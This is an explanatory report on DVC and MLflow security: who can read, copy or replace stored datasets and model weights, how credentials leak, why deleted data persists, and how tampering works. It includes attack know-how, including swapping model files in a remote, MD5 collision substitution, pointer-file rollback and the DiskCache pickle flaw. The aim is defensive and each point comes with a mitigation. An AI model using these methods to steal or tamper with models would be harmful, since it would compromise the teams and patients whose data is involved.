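# DVC and MLflow security: who can read, copy or replace the datasets and models they hold

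## How DVC and MLflow store datasets and models

DVC (Data Version Control) and MLflow are open-source tools that machine-learning teams use to track their datasets and trained models. Repeated training produces many versions of the data, the settings and the model, and Git, the standard system for tracking changes to source code, handles large files poorly. Both tools therefore keep a small record of each version in one place and the large files in another, usually a bucket, which is a named container with its own access rules in a cloud storage service such as Amazon S3. The most valuable file in the bucket is often the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has the file can run.

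Databricks, a data-processing company, introduced MLflow in 2018. Two years later the project moved to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software. The Linux Foundation (2020) reported more than 2 million downloads a month at the time. Databricks still maintains MLflow, according to the package information for MLflow (2026) version 3.10.1. On the package page of MLflow 3.18.0, released in November 2026, the project's developers report over 60 million downloads a month. An outside index, ecosyste.ms, counted 60.8 million across the project's 39 packages. The number of users is far lower. Download counts can include automated builds and mirror sites, according to PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to mlflow*, and one installation can count several times because the main package installs smaller ones with it.

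lakeFS (2025), a company that sells version control for very large data collections, announced on November 18, 2025 that it had acquired DVC from Iterative.ai. It promised to keep DVC as an independent open-source tool for data scientists with smaller datasets. The package information for DVC (2026) lists Treeverse, the company behind lakeFS, as maintainer. DepScope, an automated package index, counted about 724,000 DVC downloads a week in spring 2026, roughly a twentieth of MLflow's figure, and the same doubts apply to this count. In mid-November 2026 the latest release of DVC was still 3.67.1, from March 31.

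### A dataset in DVC

DVC is a program that people run on their own machines. On the front page of the DVC repository, its developers describe it as like Git-LFS (an extension that moves large files out of Git) "but without a server". Most of what is unusual about DVC's security follows from its lack of a server.

Suppose a data scientist has a file of training examples, data.xml, in a project that Git already tracks, and runs the command "dvc add" on it. The reference page for DVC's *add* command follows this very case. DVC reads the file and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, with a function called MD5. It places the file in a local folder, the cache. It adds data.xml to the list of files that Git must ignore, so that the data itself never enters the Git repository. Finally it writes a pointer file, data.xml.dvc, which holds almost nothing:

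```
outs:
  - md5: 6137cde4893c59f76f005a8123d8e8e6
    path: data.xml
```

The data scientist commits this pointer file to Git in place of the data. For a model from an automated training pipeline, DVC writes the hash to dvc.lock, which does the same job. A pointer file can also include a few other fields, such as the size of the data and the name of the storage location to fetch it from. The DVC file format specification allows only MD5 as the hash function.

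DVC uses the hash to decide where to store the file. The first two characters become the name of a folder and the other thirty become the name of the file, as DVC's *Internal Directories and Files* describes. In the example, the data is stored at files/md5/61/37cde4893c59f76f005a8123d8e8e6. DVC does not encrypt the file, although the loss of its original name can make it seem secret. In the project's example, a standard Unix utility recognises the cached copy as plain text.

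DVC creates one pointer file for a whole directory, even a folder of ten thousand images. The hash in that file identifies an index in the cache, with the ending ".dir". The index lists every image's original name beside its hash, so anyone who can read it can recover the names.

DVC derives a file's storage address only from a hash of its contents, so it stores identical files once. When a file changes, the new version gets a new address and the old version stays where it was. The team can therefore use an old Git commit to retrieve the exact data it used at the time. A dataset that somebody replaced last year is probably still in storage.

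To share the data, the data scientist runs "dvc push", which uploads it from their machine to the DVC remote, the storage location that the team has chosen outside the Git repository. DVC reads the hashes in the pointer files and dvc.lock, checks which of the corresponding data files the remote lacks, and uploads those under the same hash-based names. The pointer files need a separate "git push", according to the page on DVC's *push* command.

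A colleague who clones the Git repository gets the code, the pointer files and a configuration file with the remote's address, but no data. To get the data, the colleague runs "dvc pull". According to DVC's documentation for that command, DVC reads the hashes, downloads the matching files into the colleague's cache, and links them into the project under their proper names.

DVC did not check at any point in this sequence whether the colleague may have the data. It has no accounts or list of permissions. It uses whatever cloud credentials it finds on the user's machine, and the storage provider accepts or refuses them. Users can also set credentials for a specific project, and DVC's *Remote Storage* guide tells them to put these in a second configuration file, which Git ignores, to keep them out of the shared repository.

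A DVC project therefore has two separate sets of permissions. The Git hosting service controls who can read or change the pointer files, and the bucket's rules control who can read or overwrite the data. DVC does not synchronize the two. If a company removes a departing engineer from the Git repository but forgets to revoke their access to the bucket, the engineer can still use their cloud credentials to read every dataset whose hash is in an old copy of the project.

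### A model in MLflow

MLflow does have a server, and a team installation has three parts, which the self-hosting guide for MLflow sets out:

- The tracking server is a web service that records experiments, training runs and models, and that can pass files to users.
- A database holds the records themselves. The default is SQLite, which keeps everything in a single file, and larger teams tend to use PostgreSQL.
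- The artifact store, usually a bucket, holds the artifacts. An artifact is any file that a training run produces, above all the model file with its weights.

MLflow's *Artifact Stores* page also lists images and data files among the artifacts, so training data can end up in the artifact store if a team logs it. MLflow's *Architecture Overview* says cheap bulk storage suits these files better than the database because they are too large for the database and people open them less often. Someone working alone doesn't need a server.

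In an MLflow tutorial on remote tracking, a script trains a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, on a public diabetes dataset. While the script runs, the MLflow client library sends the settings (100 trees, at most six levels deep) and the results to the tracking server, which writes them to the database. When training ends, the library sends the model file to the server, which writes it to the bucket with its own cloud credentials. Later downloads go from the bucket through the server to the user.

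At this point the model is one of possibly thousands of artifacts. To mark it as fit for use, somebody registers it in the model registry, the catalogue of named models and their numbered versions. The first model a team registers under a name becomes version 1, and the next becomes version 2. Each version has a link to the run that produced it and a "source" field, which gives the location of the version's files. This definition comes from the reference page for the *Model Version* record in Databricks' hosted registry, and the open-source server uses the field in the same way.

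A program in production then loads the model by name and version number, or by alias, a label that can be moved between versions. MLflow's registry guide uses the alias "champion" for the version that should serve live traffic. If someone moves the alias from version 1 to version 2, the program loads a different file the next time it fetches the model, with no change to its code. Teams like aliases for this reason, but it also makes the right to move an alias about as useful to an attacker as the right to overwrite the model file. Many of these files are pickles, a Python format that can run code on loading, so a malicious file could do more than make wrong predictions.

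The two tools identify files in different ways. A DVC pointer file names a file by its contents, and an MLflow model version names a place. If someone overwrites the file at that place, the version delivers something new while its entry in the registry stays the same. (The hash in a DVC pointer file exposes a swap of this kind only if something recomputes it after the download.)

Names of S3 buckets are unique across all Amazon customers, so when a team deletes a bucket, a stranger can create another with the same name, and MLflow would keep sending artifacts to it. To prevent this, the operator can enter the account number of the bucket's rightful owner in MLflow's settings, and Amazon then refuses any request that reaches a bucket in another account.

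MLflow keeps a deleted run's records and artifacts so that the user can restore the run. The weights stay in the bucket until an administrator runs a separate clean-up command.

### Direct and proxied access

The tutorial's model passed through the tracking server on its way to the bucket. This is called proxied access, and it is the default. With direct access, users read and write the bucket with their own cloud credentials and get only the file's address from the server. Recent versions of MLflow add a third option for Amazon S3, in which the server signs a temporary link that lets the user transfer the file directly to or from the bucket.

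```
PROXIED ACCESS
  user  -- request -->  tracking server  -- server's credentials -->  bucket
  Bucket credentials: on the server only.

DIRECT ACCESS
  user  -- "where is the file?" -->  tracking server
  user  -- user's own credentials -->  bucket
  Bucket credentials: with every user.

SIGNED LINK
  user  -- request -->  tracking server (signs a link with its credentials)
  user  -- link -->  bucket
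  Bucket credentials: on the server only,
  but the link works for anyone who has it until it expires.
```

Under proxied access, the tracking server holds the key to the storage bucket, so a data scientist's stolen laptop does not contain it. But according to MLflow's tracking-server guide, users get "an assumed role of access to all artifacts" that the server itself can reach. A role is a named set of permissions. Because every request reaches the bucket under the server's role, the bucket's own permissions cannot separate one user's files from another's. Only the tracking server can do that, and if it misses a check, nothing else will block the request.

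With direct access, the cloud provider can identify each user and apply separate rules to each, if someone has written them. But MLflow's permissions no longer protect the files, so a user barred from an experiment in MLflow can still copy its weights if the bucket's rules allow it. MLflow's developers acknowledge that direct access "might not be a good practice for access and security governance" and offer it to teams that want to keep the load of large transfers off the server.

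Signed links are a middle option between direct access to the bucket and access through the server. A download link expires after 300 seconds by default, which gives a script time to pass it on but makes it useless to someone who finds it in an old log. The server needs bucket credentials to sign links, so if a team chose direct access to keep credentials off the server, its users cannot download files through signed links on MLflow's web pages.

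An MLflow installation can easily mix direct and proxied access to storage. MLflow records the storage location in each experiment at creation, so experiments created before a switch to proxied access keep their direct location. A team that switches to take bucket credentials away from its users has to create new experiments for them. The old credentials have to stay valid as long as anyone still works in the old experiments.

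### Authentication and authorization

Authentication means checking who is making a request, and authorization means checking whether that user is allowed to make it. When a data scientist logs in with the right password, the server has authenticated them. If they then try to delete another team's model, authorization should stop them. If a server authenticates users but doesn't check authorization, anyone with a valid password, including a stolen one, has full access to everything on it.

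With DVC, the Git hosting service and the storage provider perform both checks. A plain MLflow installation performs neither. A new MLflow tracking server is protected because it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. To share it with a team, an administrator has to open it to the network, which does not turn on a login. MLflow's developers describe the built-in server as "unauthenticated and unencrypted" and recommend against exposing it broadly.

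MLflow offers login by password, by single sign-on (one company account for many services) or through a plugin. Its developers also recommend running it on a private network or behind a reverse proxy, a separate web server that can require credentials before forwarding a request. When MLflow's own login is on, its roles and permissions can control which users may read or change each experiment and model.

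Since version 3.5.0, MLflow has checked the host name in a request and limited which websites may call the server from a visitor's browser. These checks stop a malicious web page from reaching an internal server through an employee's browser, but they don't identify who is making the request, as a login would. A program that connects to the server directly can pass the host name check by supplying the expected name.

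### What an attacker may want

Someone who gets past these controls may want to copy the weights, which would give them the result of expensive training in a single download. They may want to read the training data, which may contain medical records, customer messages or anything else a company has collected. They may also want to replace a model or dataset to harm whoever loads it next. Or they may want to use the server's cloud credentials, which may give access to far more than the artifact store if an administrator granted more permissions than the server needs.

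None of this is special to the two tools. Patel, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Secure MLOps*, a survey of attacks on machine-learning pipelines, cite research by IBM's X-Force security team on three commercial platforms: Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google's Vertex AI. An intruder with valid credentials could steal models and training data there and could also corrupt the data. That covers the first three aims, and it took no software flaw, only a login that worked. The access that each aim requires depends on where a tool keeps its files and records:

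| Aim | What it takes in DVC | What it takes in MLflow |
|---|---|---|
| Copy weights | Read access to the remote | Read access to the bucket, or to a tracking server that proxies it |
| Read training data | Read access to the remote | The same, if the team logs its data as artifacts |
| Replace a model or dataset | Write access to the remote, or to the pointer files in Git | Write access to the bucket, or the right to add a model version or move an alias |
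| Use the server's cloud credentials | No server exists; the credentials lie on users' and build machines | Control over the tracking server, or a flaw that makes it send requests or reveal secrets |

Reports of flaws in software like DVC and MLflow usually include a CVE and a CVSS score. A CVE is a public identifier for one known software vulnerability. CVEs don't cover an operator's unsafe settings or weaknesses in a tool's design, and the security company JFrog stresses in *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024) that these design weaknesses have no patches either. The CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Most reports give the base score, which measures "Severity, not Risk", according to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023). It doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or how much harm an attack could do on a particular server.

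In spring 2026, ecosyste.ms listed 56 security advisories for MLflow's packages over their whole history, while DepScope showed no known vulnerability in the latest DVC release. The two counts do not measure quite the same thing, and much of the gap is probably because MLflow has a server that can contain flaws and DVC does not. Neither count would include a DVC remote that is open to the whole internet.

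## Copying data and weights from a DVC remote

A thief usually needs only a working cloud credential to copy a model out of a DVC remote, and DVC does not control who has one. In *Compliance*, an undated thread on DVC's forum, michaelwdownie asked how a compliance team could act as gatekeeper for a firm's data. DVC's team replied that the tool had no access control of its own "yet" and relied on the settings of the Git host and the storage. DVC's *Data Registry* page similarly advises limiting access at the storage.

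Git LFS, which DVC's developers compare to their tool, has a server that can tie permission to download large files to permission to read the repository. Chen, Wang and colleagues write in *Unveiling Security Vulnerabilities in Git Large File Storage Protocol* that such a server should let only people who can read a repository download its large files. GitLab failed to enforce this in a flaw known as CVE-2019-6786. A user who knew the hash and size of a private file could attach the stored file to their own repository, because GitLab did not check that the user had uploaded its contents. Chen and colleagues tested 14 Git platforms and found 36 new flaws, some of which leaked private files. DVC can't have a flaw of this kind because it has no such check, and a hash from a DVC pointer file doesn't give access to the data by itself.

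### One remote with three kinds of file

Suppose a hospital research group keeps three things in one DVC project. Anyone may use sample.csv, a file of invented patient records. A folder of 5,000 real scans is confidential, and so is model.pkl, the model that the group trained on them. The group has set up a single remote, a bucket called hospital-ml, and pushes everything there (hashes shortened):

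```
GIT REPOSITORY                       BUCKET hospital-ml
sample.csv.dvc   md5: 3f9a...        files/md5/3f/9a...
model.pkl.dvc    md5: 3fd1...        files/md5/3f/d1...
scans.dvc        md5: b07c....dir    files/md5/b0/7c....dir  (index of names)
                                     files/md5/00/...  to  files/md5/ff/...

(the 5,000 scans)
.dvc/config      s3://hospital-ml
```

The public sample and the confidential model are both in folder 3f because their hashes happen to begin with the same two characters. The scans are spread across all 256 possible folders, about twenty in each. Amazon S3 lets an administrator limit a user to certain folders, but no folder here corresponds to a dataset. The administrator could list exact addresses instead, but the scans would need 5,000 of them, and a new one whenever a scan changed. In practice, the smallest unit that the storage rules can protect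 is a whole remote.

DVC's *Amazon S3 and Compatible Servers* describes settings that attach an access list to each file DVC uploads. These settings apply to the whole remote, so they don't distinguish between datasets either. If the group chose "public-read" to make the sample public, and the bucket allowed it, every scan the group later pushed to that remote would be public too.

Someone who can read the bucket but not the Git repository, such as a cloud engineer from another department or a thief with a stolen key, can download the sample, the scans, the model and every earlier version that the group has pushed. The hash-based names are only a small obstacle, since the index of the scans is in the bucket too and the model may well stand out by its size. If the group also pushes its run cache, DVC's log of past pipeline runs, the bucket also contains copies of dvc.lock, according to DVC's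 page on internal files, and these connect a pipeline's outputs to their hashes. Access to the bucket doesn't include the group's code, which may hardly matter for a model in a common format, but a custom model could take some work to run without it.

An outside contractor with access to Git but no cloud credential can see the training code, the bucket's address, and the name and hash of each of the three items, often with the size and the number of files. The contractor cannot read the items' contents or the names of individual scans, because the index that lists those names is also in the bucket. If the contractor has obtained a model file from somewhere else, however, they can compute its MD5 hash and compare it with the one in Git to find out whether the file is the hospital's.

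The arrangement fails when the group wants to give outsiders only the sample. If it grants them read access to the bucket, they can also download the scans and the model. Withholding the right to list the bucket's contents won't help if the outsiders can read the Git repository. They can get the addresses of the model and the index from the pointer files, then use the index to find every scan.

In *Dvc and S3 permissions management*, Javi described a team that was considering one S3 bucket for all its DVC repositories. With read access to the whole bucket, each colleague could have read all of the company's data. The team thought of creating a senior role with access to everything and a junior role with access to particular folders. This can work when each repository has its own folder, but someone then has to maintain permissions in both GitHub and S3.

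### Where the credentials are

Every machine that pulls or pushes data needs a credential for the remote, unless the remote is public. DVC can find one in several places:

| Place | Who or what can read it |
|---|---|
| The committed file, .dvc/config | Everyone who can read the Git repository, including its history |
| .dvc/config.local | People and programs with access to that one copy of the project; Git ignores the file |
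| Global or system configuration | The same, for all of a user's projects or all users of a machine |
| Environment variables | Programs started in that session, including build scripts |
| Cloud profile or credentials file | Programs that run under the user's account |

DVC's *config* page warns against putting secrets in the committed file, but according to DVC's *remote modify*, the command that changes a remote's settings writes to that file unless the user adds "--local". If a data scientist sets an Azure storage key and forgets the option, the key goes into a file that Git tracks, and the next commit and push will expose it to everyone with access to the repository. Lightrun's *Use `--local` for basic remote setup* reproduces a complaint from a user who found this "really scary" with Azure connection strings, which can contain an account's key. The default is still the committed file,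 though DVC's current Azure examples include "--local" for every secret.

The team has to revoke the leaked key at the cloud provider. Deleting it in a later commit is not enough, because Git keeps the old version of the file. Credentials also spread to forks (other people's copies of a repository), backups and build logs, according to GitHub's guide to leaked secrets.

The local file only keeps a key out of Git. Someone who zips the project folder for a colleague, or copies the whole folder into a container image, also copies the key.

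Data scientists' notebooks, which store code alongside its output, can also leak keys. If a cell sets an access key or prints the environment variables, the key becomes part of the notebook, and the owner may later commit both together. TechRepublic's *AI Giants Accidentally Leaking Secrets on GitHub* lists notebooks and deleted forks among the places that many AI teams fail to scan.

An automated build that tests a model has to download it first, so the build system also needs a credential, often in an environment variable. A script that prints its environment for debugging can copy the credential into the build log. Anyone who can edit the script can also use the credential, even if they have no rights to the bucket themselves.

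Some leaks come from people's work habits and have little to do with how a project is set up. Krebs on Security's *CISA Admin Leaked AWS GovCloud Keys on Github* (2026) described a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, who had exposed keys to Amazon's government cloud. A security researcher quoted in the article suspected that the contractor was using the GitHub repository to sync files between a work laptop and a home computer. The article doesn't concern DVC, but the same habit would also expose the key to a DVC remote.

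### How often this happens

Nobody appears to have published a count of leaked DVC credentials or publicly accessible DVC remotes. One reason may be that DVC has no credentials of its own, so a scanner that finds an Amazon key in a DVC project will record it as an Amazon key.

GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted about 28.65 million leaked secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026). Of the secrets that were valid when GitGuardian detected them in 2022, 64% still worked four years later. The cloud security firm Wiz found leaked secrets at 65% of the Forbes AI 50 companies with a presence on GitHub, SecurityWeek reported. Wiz searched full commit histories, deleted forks and workflow logs, and a simpler scan would have missed some of these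 secrets.

Both companies sell protection against such leaks, and neither figure shows how many of the keys opened a storage bucket. The numbers are high enough that some of the keys probably opened DVC remotes, but they don't support an estimate of how many.

### Deleted data that stays in the remote

A leaked key can also expose data that the team believes it has deleted. In *How do I remove files which are no longer tracked by DVC*, shaijujanardhanan described removing a folder from a project with a DVC command, then committing and pushing the change. The folder could still be downloaded from the remote using an older commit. By design, the command removes only the pointer file.

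To delete the data itself, a user has to run "dvc gc" (for garbage collection). As DVC's *gc* page explains, the command cleans only the cache on the user's own machine unless the user adds the option "--cloud". The user specifies which data to keep, and DVC deletes the rest. Suppose the hospital group has removed the pointer file for the scans from its main branch and now wants the scans out of the bucket. The result depends on what it tells DVC to keep:

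| Data to keep | What happens to the scans |
|---|---|
| Data from all commits | They stay, because old commits refer to them |
| Data from all current branches and tags | They go, unless another branch or a tag still refers to them |
| Data in the current working copy only | They go, along with earlier versions of the sample and the model |

The group might easily choose the first option because it sounds safest, but it would leave the scans in place. None of the options deletes one named dataset and keeps everything else in the project's history. To do that, somebody would have to take the hashes from the old pointer file and index, then delete the matching files at the storage provider.

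Data deleted from a cloud remote during cleanup can't be recovered unless another remote or a backup has it. If several projects share a remote, running the cleanup command from one of them can delete files that the others need, so the user has to list those projects as well. Anyone allowed to upload files to a storage server over SSH can also delete their own, according to a reply to alombard in *Dvc garbage collector permissions for remote SSH*. The reply suggests a scheduled job that changes the owner of each file after upload.

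Amazon S3 can let users add files to a bucket without letting them delete any. In *S3 remote permissions and integrity best practices*, meby planned to protect a team's data by keeping old versions of every file and denying users the right to delete. The reply confirmed that everyday work with DVC doesn't require that right and that only "dvc gc" does. This protects well against accidents, but it makes permanent deletion harder because an ordinary delete request on such a bucket only hides the file. An administrator has to remove the old versions separately, and even then copies may survive in colleagues' caches.

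### Limiting what one credential can copy

The hospital group would gain most from keeping data at each level of sensitivity in a separate remote with its own bucket. It can still use a single Git repository because, according to DVC's file specification, a pointer file can name the remote for its data. A contractor with a key to the sample's bucket can then get only the sample. For data that should never leave one machine, a setting in the pointer file can stop DVC from uploading it, but the remote will then hold no shared copy or backup.

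Each additional remote brings more permissions to manage and another chance to choose the wrong remote. According to DVC's *remote add*, commands such as "dvc push" use the default remote unless the user names another. If the public bucket is the default and somebody forgets to name the restricted one, a new batch of scans is uploaded to the public bucket. Making the most restricted remote the default is safer, because the same mistake then only keeps the sample from people who should have it. Garbage collection also needs more care, because cleaning one remote can delete files stored there if their pointer files don't name that remote.

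Splitting a remote also takes up more storage. In *Restrict access to DVC repo*, DVC's team recommended separate storage for development and production to andreassand, who worked with medical data that could not be recovered if lost. The team listed duplicated data among the drawbacks and said DVC had not solved this. If a remote is split late, the old shared bucket also keeps its copies of the scans until somebody deletes them.

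Whether to split the Git repository too depends on who needs to read which datasets. In the *Compliance* thread, DVC's team first suggested a separate repository and bucket for each data source, and then a single central repository for all datasets. The central repository suited michaelwdownie's firm, where all data scientists were to have the same read access. If some people must not know that a dataset exists, it needs its own repository.

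The two sets of permissions also have to be kept in sync. One person in Javi's thread suggested, but had not tested, a scheduled job that reads the members of a GitHub team and updates the S3 permissions to match. This would save a lot of manual work and remove an engineer's S3 access after they leave the team. But the job's credential would need permission to change access to every bucket the job manages, and would therefore be more dangerous than any single user's.

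Short-lived credentials reduce the risk from old leaks, because a key that expires after a few hours will usually be useless by the time a stranger finds it in the Git history. A thief who gets the key while it is still valid may need only minutes to copy a model. DVC accepts temporary Amazon keys, which come with a session token, and can also use a cloud profile that obtains fresh ones. With short-lived keys, people have to sign in more often, and a long upload may fail if the key expires halfway.

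The team can give automated builds read-only credentials. DVC's documentation asks for Amazon permissions to list the bucket and to read, write and delete files, but a build that only tests a model needs just the list and read permissions. With only those, a hijacked build can't replace or delete data. It can still copy everything in the remote, so the team should also restrict the credential to the one remote that the build uses. Builds that upload new models need write access, so the team has to maintain two kinds of credential.

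Downloading from a public bucket requires no credential, so it is a reasonable choice only if everything in it can be public. DVC's example dataset registry works this way. Anyone can download its datasets from a read-only web address, but uploading requires Amazon credentials. The hospital group could publish its sample like this, as long as the bucket contains nothing else.

Encryption at the storage provider offers limited protection, and DVC doesn't request it by default. With Amazon's basic option, the provider decrypts a file for anyone who has permission to read it, including a thief with a stolen access key. If the team manages the encryption key separately, a reader needs permission to use that key as well as access to the bucket. The team then has to keep a third set of permissions consistent with the other two.

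### Permissions in lakeFS

lakeFS, from the company that now maintains DVC, has a server that can check permissions for individual files. As lakeFS's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* describes, the server identifies the user, works out which actions and files a request involves, and compares these with the user's policies. A policy can cover a repository, a path inside it or files with a certain label, and a rule that denies access overrides any rule that allows it. The hospital group could keep all three items in one repository and let contractors read only the sample. (A rule based on labels would block downloads of the scans, but their names would still show up in listings.) Users don't need credentials for the bucket, because lakeFS can give them temporary signed links to individual files. The group would still have to close the bucket to everyone else, or a user with a cloud credential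 could bypass the server.

These permissions come only with the paid editions. In *Why We're Moving ACLs Out of Core lakeFS*, Katz and Orr (2024) announced that the open-source version would support a single user and have no built-in authorization, because maintaining the authorization code took too much effort away from data versioning. Teams on the free version that want separate permissions for each user can write their own permission server or build the old one from code that lakeFS has frozen and does not officially support.

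## Tampering through a DVC repository

Someone who can write to a DVC remote can change the data that other people download. In the hospital group's project, a thief with a key to the hospital-ml bucket could upload a different model to the address of model.pkl, files/md5/3f/d1..., without touching the Git repository, so the pointer file would still show the original model's hash. With DVC's default settings, a new colleague who ran "dvc pull" would download the thief's model without any warning.

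### When DVC checks the hash

Changing one byte of a file gives a completely different MD5 hash, so comparing hashes after a download can reveal damaged or replaced files. This works only if DVC recomputes the hash, which it usually doesn't do by default. According to DVC's page on the "remote modify" command, the "verify" option makes "dvc pull" and "dvc fetch" (which downloads files into the cache only) recalculate the hashes and compare them with the pointer files. The option is on by default for Google Drive remotes. Users have to turn it on for Amazon S3, and it may slow downloads.

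tfriedel, in *How to identify data corruption?*, described an upload to S3 that had stopped partway. DVC later downloaded the shortened file without complaint, although its MD5 hash did not match the one in the pointer file. The command "dvc status" found nothing wrong either, even with the option that looks at the remote. tfriedel noticed only because other code failed on the file.

The first reply recommended "verify". Two later replies said that DVC checks files from S3 by default, which contradicts both the documentation and tfriedel's experience. One of those replies also suggested finding corruption with "dvc checkout", the command that links cached files into the project. That is doubtful too, because the notes for a DVC 3.0 pre-release, as republished on the website NewReleases, list the change "checkout: don't validate cache".

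A deliberate swap would go unnoticed in the same way, and the owner of the original could not easily undo it, because DVC skips an upload when the remote already has a file at that address. Adding the file to DVC again did not help tfriedel, who first had to delete the bad copy on S3 by hand.

The swap affects only people who don't yet have the original in their cache, such as new colleagues and automated builds that start on an empty machine. The engineer who trained the model still gets the original file. A bad file that has reached a cache can stay there. In *DVC Cache causing problems when a pull is corrupted*, delano reported that DVC 2.47.0 treated incomplete files as up to date after a machine crashed during a download. A team that turns on "verify" after an attack should therefore also empty its caches.

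When the check fails, DVC deletes the file but barely reports the failure. *DVC removes files after pull*, a forum thread with logs from August 2024, describes a 12 GB download from Google Drive. DVC found that the hash was wrong and removed the file, but still reported "1 file fetched". The reason appeared only in the detailed log. The user had a good copy elsewhere, so a failed transfer is more likely than an attack, but an attack would have looked the same. An automated build should keep the detailed log and stop if an expected file is missing after the download.

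By contrast, git-annex, another tool for keeping large files outside Git's normal storage, verifies downloads by default. Its *day 321 download verification* explains that Git always verifies what it receives and that skipping the check could weaken security in some uses. Users can turn verification off, including for a single remote.

A thief could also attack a folder through its index of names and hashes. The thief could swap two of the hashes so that a healthy patient's scan takes the name of a sick patient's, without changing any image. Recomputing the index's hash and comparing it with the one recorded in the pointer file in Git would reveal the swap, but checking only the images' hashes would not.

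### Collisions and second preimages

Even with "verify" on, an attacker would succeed with a harmful file that has the same MD5 hash as the original. The difficulty of making such a file depends on who made the original.

To replace the model that the hospital group trained, the thief would need a second preimage, which is a different file with the same hash. Finding one by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts, and no practical shortcut is publicly known. MD5 therefore still gives good protection for data that the group made itself, against someone who can write only to the remote.

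A collision is a pair of files that somebody makes together so that both have the same hash. This is much easier than matching the hash of an existing file, because the attacker can vary both files. Trial and error would take about 2^64 attempts for a perfect hash function of MD5's length, but MD5 has flaws that make collisions much faster to find. Cryptographers published the first ones in 2004, and an ordinary computer can now make a simple one in seconds. With more computing power, an attacker can take two different files and add bytes to each until the hashes match.

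Suppose an outside contractor supplies the hospital with a trained model. The contractor prepares a sound version and a harmful one with the same MD5 hash, and delivers the sound one. The group tests it and approves the pointer file. If the contractor can still write to the remote, they can then put the harmful version at the same address. Its hash matches the one in the pointer file, so DVC cannot detect the replacement, even with "verify".

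This attack works only if the contractor supplies the original file and both files contain some random-looking bytes. These bytes are easy to hide in a model, an image or an archive, but would stand out in a plain table of patient records.

| What the attacker can do | Replacement | With "verify" off | With "verify" on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to the remote | Any other file | DVC accepts it | DVC deletes it |
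| Write to the remote | Second preimage of the original | DVC accepts it | DVC would accept it, but nobody is known to be able to make one |
| Write to the remote, after supplying the original | The other file of a collision | DVC accepts it | DVC accepts it |
| Write to the remote and to Git | Any file, with its hash in a new pointer file | DVC accepts it | DVC accepts it |

A team that takes data from people it doesn't fully trust can compute a second hash with SHA-256, a newer function with no publicly known collisions. DVC's pointer files have no place for a second hash, so the team would have to keep these hashes in a separate file in Git and write its own code to check them.

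### Changes to the Git repository

An attacker who can change the Git repository and write to the remote can upload a harmful file under its own hash and put that hash in the pointer file, without having to defeat MD5. Without write access to the remote, they can still change the pointer file back to the hash of an older file. If the hospital had replaced a model because it missed certain tumours, a one-line change could bring that model back, provided the old file was still in the bucket.

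If an attacker changes the remote's address in the committed configuration file to their own bucket, colleagues who pull the change with Git will download data from that bucket. Because the bucket starts empty, their next "dvc push" could also upload every file that the current pointer files refer to and that they have in their caches. The attacker would have to let strangers write to the bucket, which cloud providers allow.

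### Commands in dvc.yaml

DVC can also run the steps that turn data into a model. A file called dvc.yaml lists these steps, with a command for each. One step from the example on the front page of the DVC repository looks roughly like this in the file:

```
stages:
  train:
    cmd: python train.py
    deps:
      - features/
      - train.py
    outs:
      - model.p
```

When a user runs "dvc repro", DVC executes the pipeline's commands in a shell under that user's account, so they can read the user's files and use their cloud credentials. DVC's developers compare these pipelines to makefiles and say that users can "automatically reproduce anyone's experiment". Reproducing a stranger's experiment means running the stranger's code, and because DVC is designed to do this, no patch will remove the risk.

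Reading dvc.yaml before running the pipeline helps only a little, because the command above looks harmless but train.py could contain any code. Users can read that code before running it, since "dvc pull" downloads data without running the pipeline.

Automated builds are more exposed because they may run a change before anyone has read it. If the hospital's build system runs "dvc repro" on every proposed change, including those from outsiders, a stranger can run commands with the build's credentials. The group can require a member's approval before such a build starts. It can also split the job, so that one machine downloads the data with a read-only credential and another runs the pipeline with no credentials and no network connection. A virtual machine that the group deletes afterwards works well as the second machine. Pipelines that download packages or data as they run would need changes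 first.

DVC can also reuse a result from the run cache, its log of past runs, when the inputs and the command are the same. If a team shares this log through the remote, it seems from DVC's description that someone with write access to the remote could plant a false entry that links a genuine command to a harmful output. A colleague who downloaded the entry and reproduced the step might then get that output without the command running. "Verify" would not help, because the expected hash would come from the false entry. If the team had already committed a result for the same step, the colleague would see a different hash in dvc.lock, but a new combination of inputs would have no earlier hash for comparison.

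### The DiskCache flaw

On a shared machine, another user may be able to attack DVC without access to the repository or the remote, through DiskCache, a Python library that saves values on disk for reuse. DiskCache stores many kinds of values as pickles, which can run code when loaded, and it doesn't check who wrote a pickle before loading it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-69872* (2026), published on February 11, anyone who can write to a program's cache directory can run code when the program reads from it.

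Current DVC depends on this library indirectly. DepScope lists dvc-data, the part of DVC that manages data, as a requirement of DVC 3.67.1, and DiskCache as a requirement of dvc-data 3.18.3. In an older version of DVC's source code, *cache.py* builds DVC's cache directly on DiskCache and keeps the pickle format.

The directory at risk is DVC's site cache, which is separate from the cache that holds datasets and models. DVC stores small databases there so that it doesn't have to hash the same files again. On Linux the site cache is usually at /var/tmp/dvc, and *Data Disappears after pull* shows a machine with a subfolder there for one repository. Every user can normally create files in /var/tmp, but whether they can change another user's DVC databases depends on the permissions of the folders inside. DVC's documentation doesn't specify those permissions, so an administrator has to check them.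 In November 2023, the developers of platformdirs, a library that picks such locations for Python programs, changed its default for shared caches from /var/tmp to /var/cache.

The published severity scores differ widely:

| Record | Score | Assumed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| OSV's *CVE-2025-69872* (2026) | 9.8 | Attacks over a network, with no account |
| GitLab | 7.3 | Has an account on the machine |
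| OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2447* (2026) | 5.2 | Has an account on the machine |

OSV is a database of flaws in open-source software. Its lower score uses a newer version of the CVSS scale, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. The two records that assume a local account fit DVC much better. An attacker who can write to this directory on a single-user laptop can probably run code there already, but on a university server with fifty users, the flaw could let one user take over another's account and cloud credentials.

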